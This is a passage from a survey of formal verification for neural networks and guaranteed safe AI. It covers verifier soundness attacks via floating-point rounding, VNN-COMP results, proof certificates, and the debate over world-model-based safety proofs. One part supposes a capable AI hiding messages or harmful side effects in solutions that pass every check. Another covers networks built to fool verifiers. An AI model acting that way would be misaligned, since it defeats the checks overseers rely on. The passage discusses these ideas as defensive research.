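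Another way to shorten a proof is to use an understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The most direct way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. But if we know that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can check separately that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones and that the network copies each number correctly. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 16.8 million inputs but only 4,096 pairs to compare.

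The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation can't make the guarantee false, but it can make the minimum too low to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test of how good an explanation is, and lists two later studies that develop the method.

Gross and colleagues identify what they call structureless errors as the main obstacle. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and what remains looks like noise. This noise mostly cancels out in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of it pushing in the worst direction at once, and these worst cases build up from one step to the next. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour, which might work on larger networks but would no longer rule out the rare failure that an attacker looks for. Their own transformers had one attention-only layer, and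 they left larger models to future work.

### Building the network around the proof

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changed the network to make the proof easier. Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with piecewise-linear versions of the softmax and the activation function, then removed layer normalisation with almost no loss in quality. The task was to decide whether an open quotation needs a single or a double closing mark. Somani replaced the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) that mattered for this task with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position, which removed the product of query and key.

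The remaining circuit had three connections. A verification program proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts and that small changes to its last internal vector don't alter the choice. The rebuilt model was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Somani acknowledges that the claim is narrow. Running the circuit 1,280 times would be enough to establish the first part. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, not the rest of the vocabulary, and the solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. The proof also doesn't cover a backup route in the full model. With the new programs switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

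Choosing a closing bracket requires the same steps as choosing a closing quotation mark, but ordinary training evidently spread the bracket skill across the network and concentrated the quotation mark skill. When Somani looked for a bracket circuit in the model before rebuilding it, the only one that made no mistakes on new prompts used all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections had got 511 of 512 right.

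### Engineering problem or obstacle of principle

Zhang and colleagues consider the remaining gap on GPT-2 an engineering problem. They expect that tighter limits on the approximation error and more computing power will close it without new theory. Ladner and Althoff see more promise in training. When they trained a replacement network for GPT-2 with verification in mind, its largest provable difference from the original fell by about 90%, and they want developers to design language models the same way. Somani goes further, concluding that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify."

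AI could also do much of the work, as it did for Vibecheck and the long Lean proofs described earlier. A compact proof requires working out how a particular network functions, which is slow for people but might suit thousands of AI agents. Their mistakes would do little harm because a proof checker would reject a faulty proof. Nobody has yet produced a compact proof for a complete language model.

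The opposing view is that a better mathematician, human or artificial, may not help, because some true safety claims about networks probably have no short proof, as explained earlier. If much of a model's behaviour depends on structureless detail, safety claims about it could be of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that training can simply force a model to be easy to verify. One common approach limits how quickly the output can change with the input. They argue that this reduces the model's ability too much for the weak guarantees it provides, because attention often has to switch sharply from one token to another.

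None of the theorems settles the dispute, because they concern worst cases and a particular model may be much easier to verify. When a tool fails to certify a model, it would help to know whether the tool's bounds were too loose or the model was fragile. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) offers a way to test tools for loose bounds, using networks built to be robust, including some with softmax attention. If a tool can't certify one of these networks, its bounds must be too loose.

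For existing language models, fragility looks like a bigger problem than loose bounds. GPT-2 often changes its prediction when one word is replaced with a synonym, and a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every harmful text some probability. Tighter bounds can't solve either problem, but changing the model's design or trying to prove a weaker property might. Purpose-built networks are therefore the more promising route, although Somani had to rebuild part of a model to prove one choice between two punctuation marks.

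## Whether the proof can be trusted for the system that is deployed

A proof covers only the network that the tool analysed, and most tools analyse one that calculates with exact real numbers. The program that runs in an aircraft or a data centre uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every step and can behave differently from the analysed network. The verification tool can also have bugs, so a "proved" verdict can be wrong even for the exact network.

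### Rounding near a decision boundary

Suppose a neuron adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a machine has to stop if the total is more than 0.6. In exact arithmetic the total is 0.6, so the machine keeps running. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) also gives 0.6, but (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and the machine stops. Since graphics processors vary the order of additions, the same weights and input can lead to either decision.

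Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point differences between the verifier and the deployed network. They used MIPVerify, a complete tool based on mixed-integer programming, to certify 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, adjusting the brightness of each image until the tool only just certified it. They then tested each image against five standard ways of running the network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified region that the running network labelled differently. A fast but less accurate way of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

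Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a margin for rounding error, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing because a network's weights can magnify the error by any factor. Their successful attacks only had to overcome score gaps of at most 0.00032, however, so requiring a somewhat larger gap would probably have protected these two networks. Loose bounds can also provide a margin by accident, as with CROWN, which certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the adjusted ones. Jia and Rinard still fooled CROWN when they could choose the weights.

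In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks to behave differently on different computer systems. One of them labelled 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when PyTorch processed ten images at a time on a graphics processor, but only 0.11% when it processed one image at a time with the same weights. They also ran eight verification tools in ten configurations, and all ten wrongly certified images for a network that fails when the number format changes.

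The tools may have calculated correctly. Many of them round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so their bounds contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds can still miss the result a program gets by adding the same numbers in a different order. Running the tool with exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still be analysing a network that computes without rounding. Covering every possible order seems to require a great deal of computation, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

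A tool can be sound for the running program if it exactly follows the program's number format, rounding rules and order of operations. This is realistic for a small controller on a fixed chip, but much less so for a data centre. Another option is to use general software-verification tools, which can analyse the network's code directly, including its floating-point arithmetic (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

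How much rounding matters depends on who made the network. If an engineering team trains and verifies its own controller, rounding should affect only inputs very close to a boundary, and a margin is sensible even though it is not a proof. A margin offers little protection if the network comes from a supplier who wants it to pass verification.

### Wrong verdicts in VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP's organisers must also allow for rounding when they judge a reported violation. In earlier years they accepted inputs and outputs that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which in effect changed the specification. The small network never exceeds 2 on the square, but it gives 2.00002 at (1.00001, 0), just outside the square. With a tolerance, one tool could prove that the network stays within the limit, another could report this point as a violation, and both would count as correct.

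In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers ignored the output the tool reported and ran the network themselves, using one fixed version of a standard program. If the output broke the specification, the violation counted. If it came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had reported a proof.

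This makes the judging repeatable, though a different version of the program could still reverse a borderline case. It also means that a confirmed violation applies to a floating-point program, while most proofs apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic. Very close to a boundary, a proof of safety and a confirmed violation could therefore both be correct.

Eight of the 13 tools gave incorrect results in the main track.

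| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on the sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
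| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures include both false proofs and violations reported without a valid example, and the published totals do not separate the two. A false proof is much more dangerous because an invalid example is easy to detect. Agate is an early version of a new tool, and its developer says that a last-minute bug spoiled its examples. NeuralSAT and nnenum, however, are established tools. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence problems correctly, but the penalties for its 86 errors left it with no points for that benchmark.

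A low error count is only weak evidence that a tool is sound, because a false proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid violation. For example, SobolBox samples inputs, searches the most promising areas, and reports a proof if its estimate of the output range contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

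Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. It is known which half of the formulas have a solution, so the right verdict is known for every network. Four tools, including NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses networks with hidden violations that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a tool reports a proof for one of these networks, the proof must be wrong. This test exposed bugs in leading tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2026 version, which has 60 problems. The team's own tool made its only known error on that version, and also found 45 violations, more than any other tool.

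Vibecheck, the largely AI-written runner-up, had no incorrect results. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that may be partly new. On SoundnessBench, it found 39 violations, proved 14 properties and left 7 problems undecided.

Anyone can check the 1,161 violations that Vibecheck found in the main track by running the networks. Its 1,947 proofs are harder to check. α,β-CROWN reached the same totals on many benchmarks, which is good evidence that the proofs are correct, but both tools use CROWN-style bounds and could make the same mistakes. People could review Vibecheck's code, but AI models can now produce complicated tools faster than people can read them. It would be easier to check each proof separately.

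### What a certificate contains

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how a verification tool can record its reasoning for a much simpler program to check. The certificate is a tree of case splits, and each branch ends with a short calculation showing that no violation is possible there.

Take the claim that the small network's output never exceeds 2.5. Three equations describe the network, apart from its ReLUs:

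1. y − h1 − h2 = 0
2. z1 − x1 − x2 = 0
3. z2 − x1 + x2 = 0

The tool has to show that y cannot be 2.5 or more. The tree has the same three cases as the earlier branch-and-bound proof, and the certificate stores a multiplier for every equation in each case. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and replaces each h with 0 or with its z, depending on the case.

| Case | Multipliers | Resulting equation |
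|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1, 0, 0 | y − h2 = 0 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 1, 1, 0 | y − x1 − x2 = 0 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 1, 1, 1 | y − 2·x1 = 0 |

If y were at least 2.5, the left side would be at least 0.5 in every row, because the terms subtracted from y never exceed 2. It could not equal 0, so no violation exists.

The top row also depends on h2 being at most 2, which the certificate justifies with a separate entry called a bound-tightening lemma. Equation 3 shows that z2 is at most 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2. A tool would probably also record the matching lemma for h1, which this proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making certificates smaller, and dropping unused lemmas is an obvious way to do that.

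The checker goes through the tree and confirms that the splits cover every case, that each lemma follows from the ReLU rule, and that each final equation is impossible. It does not search for a proof or choose where to split. It also does no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding errors led the tool to a false proof, the check fails at the end of some branch and the checker warns the user.

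Checking a tree is simple, but the tree can be enormous, because every case needs its own entry and a hard problem can need millions of cases. As explained earlier, some true properties probably have no short certificate.

The checker can also have bugs or rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the checker built into Marabou, the solver for which Isac and colleagues' certificates were first developed, uses floating-point numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Its developers wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, so that they could also prove the checker correct. Exact arithmetic is slower, so they offer several modes, some faster but less reliable than others. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024)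 adds rules for lemmas. Each lemma has to refer to a ReLU in the network and match a pattern the checker recognises.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. Certificates would probably have exposed any false proofs among the errors in the table above. They would not solve the problem Szász and colleagues found, because the three equations describe the exact network. Some of the networks built to misbehave on particular computers could have a valid certificate.

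### One definition for running and proving

Translating a network into the file format that verification tools read can introduce errors other than rounding. A common way to export a PyTorch model is to record the operations it performs on one example. The recording can miss a path that the program would take on another input. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) also warn in *TORCHLEAN* about more ordinary mistakes, such as padding an image differently or applying the wrong attention mask. The converted network still runs, and a tool can correctly certify it, but it is not the network the developers meant to verify.

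TorchLean avoids some of these conversions by defining the network inside Lean. A developer writes code much like PyTorch's, and the system turns it into a graph of basic operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The same graph then serves several purposes:

- With exact real numbers, it is the object that theorems are about.
- With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it is a program that can run.
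- With intervals or linear bounds in place of numbers, it gives limits on the output.

Lean also rejects some mistakes before anything runs, such as connecting a layer that outputs two numbers to a layer that takes three. George and colleagues prove that TorchLean calculates gradients correctly for the operations it supports, which matters for training and for properties that involve rates of change.

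An outside tool can still do the hard search and send its bounds to TorchLean as a certificate. Lean checks the bounds against the graph, so a bug in the tool should lead to a rejected certificate rather than a false theorem. Two of TorchLean's authors also lead the α,β-CROWN team, which should help connect the two systems.

Users still have to trust Lean's small core program and read the theorem to see whether it expresses the property they want. For speed, TorchLean can also run work on Nvidia graphics processors through CUDA code, which it explicitly treats as unverified. A theorem about the graph therefore applies to a run on a graphics processor only if the CUDA code does what the graph specifies, including the rounding.

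FlashAttention is a fast way of calculating attention in blocks, and TorchLean includes theorems proving that it and the ordinary formula are equal as mathematical definitions. The theorems don't show that a particular piece of CUDA code implements FlashAttention correctly or rounds in the same way. For large models, this unverified code does nearly all the computation. TorchLean's main advantage is that it keeps assumptions about such code visible, whereas people may not notice them in the usual chain of conversions.

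### Integer networks and quantisation error

Another way to avoid disagreements about rounding is to run the network with integers. Jia and Rinard mention this option, as do Szász and colleagues. Adding integers in a different order gives the same answer, as long as no total becomes too large for the computer to store. A tool can then analyse the same arithmetic that the device performs.

Quantised networks can be harder to verify. Rounding to whole numbers turns a smooth line into a staircase, which straight-line bounds fit poorly. One VNN-COMP benchmark has three traffic-sign classifiers in which most or all of the weights are +1 or −1. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the benchmark's 45 problems, and no tool proved any of the other nine free of violations.

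Alternatively, a team can verify the original network and separately bound how far quantisation moves its output. If y never exceeds 2 in the original network and quantisation changes it by at most 0.3, y never exceeds 2.3 in the quantised version. This proves that the quantised version stays within a limit of 2.5, but not within a limit of 2.1.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculate such bounds by passing one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then taking the difference. Each neuron in a quantised network rounds its result and then clips it to the permitted range. Bounding these steps separately would add two error terms per neuron. Debbas and colleagues bound both steps together with a single term, and prove that no narrower straight strip would contain all the possible results.

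They tested two versions on ACAS Xu networks against an existing method from the tool QEBVerif. The more precise version adds constraints to the zonotopes. On the two smallest input regions, its error bounds were on average 70% to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's, and it took 65% to 80% less time. On larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower. The simpler version was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average and still gave usable bounds.

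For a small controller, these methods could connect a proof about the exact network to the integer program on the device. Proofs of inference for integer versions of language models could use the same connection, but those models are far larger than the networks Debbas and colleagues tested.

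## Whether safety can be written as a specification

Even a proof about the exact program that runs covers only that program's outputs. Suppose engineers prove that the small network never sets the machine's speed above 2.5, even with rounding. To prove that the machine injures nobody, they would also need to know how quickly it stops, where people might stand and what counts as an injury. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs about such outcomes, which require a mathematical model of the world as well as a specification.

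A few equations of motion can model one car following another, but a model for an AI that gives medical advice or designs molecules would have to include people and biology. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can describe these accurately enough for a safety proof to be meaningful.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case in *Provably safe systems*. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as people, and about those who might misuse it. They argue that even a very intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, so they want to extend proof-carrying code to physical devices. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action meets a formal specification.

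In one of their examples, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA and spread the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want a barrier at every stage. The design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, data centres would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate.

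Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large neural networks, which they consider too messy. Instead, they propose that AI discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached. This takes four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023, they thought the last two steps were the hard ones. AI has since made both much easier, at least for competition-sized programs like those in VeriContest. Writing the specification, which they want people to do with AI's help, is now more of a bottleneck.

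Some specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements such as "nobody can get into this computer without valid credentials" and leaving "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which sets out a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

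- *World model:* given the current state of the world and an action, it returns the possible next states and their probabilities. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, it can return a whole set of candidates.
- *Safety specification:* it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an AI system in a given world model, such as the probability that the system injures nobody within a year.
- *Verifier:* it calculates that number, or a limit on it.

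The system passes if the number falls in a range that society has agreed to accept. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because the verifier can check each proposed action before it takes effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how to turn such a proof into a limit on real harm. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, a controller injures nobody over n steps. Suppose also that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The model is then right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and while it is right the controller injures nobody, so the probability of a real injury is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the proof allows a probability δ of injury within the model, the limit rises to δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

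If a controller makes ten decisions a second and its model goes wrong at most once in a million steps, then with δ = 0 the limit on the risk is 3.5% after an hour and 58% after a day. To bring the limit for a day down to 0.1%, ε would have to be about one in 860 million. The true risk may be much lower, since most errors in a model hurt nobody, but the proof doesn't show that.

The proof doesn't supply ε either, so somebody has to estimate it from data. An error rate measured in ordinary operation may be far too low for an AI that searches for the best plan, because the search can lead to exactly the situations that the model gets wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) also warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

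People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing any human behaviour within stated limits instead of predicting it. The verifier then has to prove safety for all of that behaviour. A factory model, for example, might allow a worker to walk in any direction at up to two metres per second. As with interval bounds, the method is sound but may be too loose to prove anything useful. If a car's model allows every pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car may have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

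The specification also has to define harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose doctors score outcomes from 0 to 1. An assistant recommends drug A and the patient ends up at 0.4, while drug B would have led to 0.8. The advice caused harm if the default for such patients is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. To prove in advance that the advice is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what each drug would do to this patient, and somebody would have to choose the default.

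### The sceptics

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, quotes its critics at length and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the world has no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. The guarantees would therefore cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Even with good rules, he argued, a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of the relevant part of the world, and nobody has such data for a human body or brain.

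Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, turned down an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

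The talk also questions the plan to replace general AI with verified tools. Ordinary code won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using neural networks. A tool that only answers questions also becomes an agent once somebody writes a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of large models are far too complicated to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but this objection matters less because guaranteed safe AI needs proofs about the actions a model proposes, and those don't require analyzing its weights.

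### What a proof about DNA would assume

The two sides argue most about DNA synthesis, partly because they have different claims in mind. The table lists four claims someone might want to prove about a synthesis machine or its products.

| Claim | Premises about the machine | Premises about biology and people |
|---|---|---|
| This sequence will harm nobody | It makes exactly the sequence that the verifier analysed | Everything that someone could do with the sequence; its effects on any human body; a definition of harm |
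| This virus cannot infect a human cell | As above | A complete list of the proteins on human cell surfaces; reliable limits on how viral proteins interact with them |
| The machine makes no known pathogen | It compares every order with a list, and nobody can bypass the check | The list includes every dangerous sequence, altered versions too |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | As above | The people who approved the sequences judged them correctly |

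Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds dispute the first claim. Dickson argues that predicting how a virus affects people would take a molecular simulation of an entire body, and Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they say that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to infer from observations.

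Ammann defends the second claim. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, a verifier would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. It would only have to model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which is far less work than simulating a body. The test is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys crops could pass it. Ammann acknowledges that the wider screening system built on this test is too hard for current technology.

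In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro defends only the last claim. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show that no AI can make the machine produce anything else. He says he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe, but they called for design software that produces only designs "provably safe for humans" in their 2023 paper.

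The approved list makes a proof much more realistic, because nearly all the premises are about a machine that engineers can design for the purpose. The proof would establish that people control the machine. The board would still have to judge whether the DNA is harmless, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for its approval.

### Replies to the sceptics

Ammann's general answer to Dickson is that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. To prove that a component won't overheat, an engineer needs to know that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, not what it will be at each moment. The starting data can also be ranges. This works in engineering, where people know which quantities matter and can measure them. The argument is much less convincing for the effects of a new protein or a persuasive message, because nobody knows how wide the ranges would have to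 be.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to guarantee a property, then presumably nobody can guarantee it at all. That may be true, but testing can provide good evidence of safety without such a model. A clinical trial can show that a drug is safe for most patients even if nobody can simulate what it does in the body.

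Supporters also plan for errors in the model. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if they diverge. One such design, the black-box simplex architecture, also makes the proof easier. At each step, the verifier only checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. For the machine, the verifier checks that it could still brake in time, so the proof has to cover only a fraction of a second of the advanced controller's behavior instead of a year.

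In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because a valid proof can rest on a false premise, which a monitor may detect. But the comment is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed". A backup also can't help once the damage is irreversible, as it is after a virus has been released.

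A very capable AI might hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. The requirement would rule out most useful tasks, such as designing a drug or writing a program, because they have many acceptable solutions. Ammann allows for a weaker version that limits how much choice the AI has.

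The two sides agree that it would be hard to prove a chatbot safe. Dalrymple and colleagues write that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Ammann goes further and says that guaranteed safe AI isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The approach suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

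Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite such closed domains to argue that the plan is feasible, but cite advanced general AI to argue that it is important. This is a reasonable criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro, whose paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". Ammann makes the weaker claims that securing software and infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI or its users could do, and that the approach deserves funding alongside others.

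### Do theorems rule out proofs of safety?

Some researchers argue that a general proof of AI safety is mathematically impossible. The scope of their theorems depends on how they define the system and what they count as safe.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what programs do, not how their code looks. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from the halting problem. If we take a program that prints nothing and add an instruction at the end to print a banned word, the new program prints the word exactly when the original stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program prints the word could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved is impossible.

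A network with fixed weights and a limited input is a finite object, so Rice's theorem doesn't make its safety undecidable. In principle, a computer could run it on every input and check every output. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length prompts. Running them all would take too much computing time, which is also the obstacle in the hardness results for ReLU networks.

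The theorem does apply to agents that can write and run any program with unlimited time and memory, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer every time. A checker that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and so is a proof about one particular agent. Omohundro relies on this when he replies to Hatfield-Dodds that engineers can choose designs they are able to prove safe.

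Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- *Safe:* it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- *Trusted:* people assume that it is safe.
- *AGI:* it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

One task is to say whether a given program always stops. The simplest version of the proof uses a program that queries the AI system about whether that same program always stops. If the system answers "it always stops", the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops immediately. A safe system can't answer "it always stops", because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines. The system itself has to decline to answer, so by this definition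 it isn't an AGI.

This theorem applies to fixed networks as well as agents. It limits which questions the system can answer, not what other people can prove about it. In this case the system stays safe by declining to answer. The definition of safety doesn't cover injuries or dangerous advice, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that more practical definitions might avoid the conflict.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws the broadest conclusion, that no system can be both truly general and permanently certified as safe. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite itself without restriction. It defines a safety property as any set of input-output behaviours that includes the behaviour of some programs and excludes that of others.

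The paper confirms that an exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system. In the worst case this is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for finite systems of every size, but a company that wants to verify one network doesn't need such an algorithm.

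The paper's theorem on self-modification is about a rule that turns each program into its successor. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. But the theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system could instead be allowed to replace itself only with a program that comes with a valid proof of safety, and otherwise stay as it is. If the proof checker is sound and the system can't alter it, a safe program never has an unsafe successor, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions like this as a sacrifice of generality. They are, because the system would have to pass up improvements it couldn't prove safe, but many people would accept that.

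Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only once a system stops changing its behaviour. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a system that alternates forever between two different programs, both proved safe, stays safe even though it never stops changing.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

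In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, explained why it was changing course. Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI to write mathematical models and proofs, but cancelled it shortly before applications closed because ordinary AI models now seemed likely to acquire many of those skills anyway.

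Ammann has since become programme director and written the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). It moves the £18 million set aside for that training to open-source tools for building and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

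Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, had put verified software on a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. AI could make such verification much cheaper.

Neither change came from a failed attempt to build a world model, so the new plan doesn't settle the argument with the sceptics. But it moves the work to where their objections are weakest, because a firewall deals mostly with other software, where the gap between model and world is smaller. Some gap remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

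Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In May 2026, convincing demonstrations were still a goal of the programme, which ends in late 2027. The hope is to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests it may be better to check for consistency than for correctness. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring how far such models differ from the environment they describe. Reliable measurements could help supply the missing value of ε.

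As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A verifier could check a system against that limit, but people would have to decide how much extra risk to allow.

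## Whether a proof of safety can be joined to a proof of origin

A specification protects customers only if the model that answers them is the one that meets it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose network sorts patients by risk from the symptoms they report. A typo or a synonym should not change a patient's risk level, and the hospital could run a verification tool to prove that it doesn't. But the hospital cannot publish the weights, because they might reveal health records from the training data. Patients would have to take the hospital's word that the network passed verification and that it is the one in use.

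### The joint claim

Call the published commitment c, the region X and the customer's input x. The joint claim is that there are weights w for which three things hold:

1. c is a commitment to w.
2. With weights w, the network meets the specification for every input in X.
3. With weights w, the network gives the output y at x.

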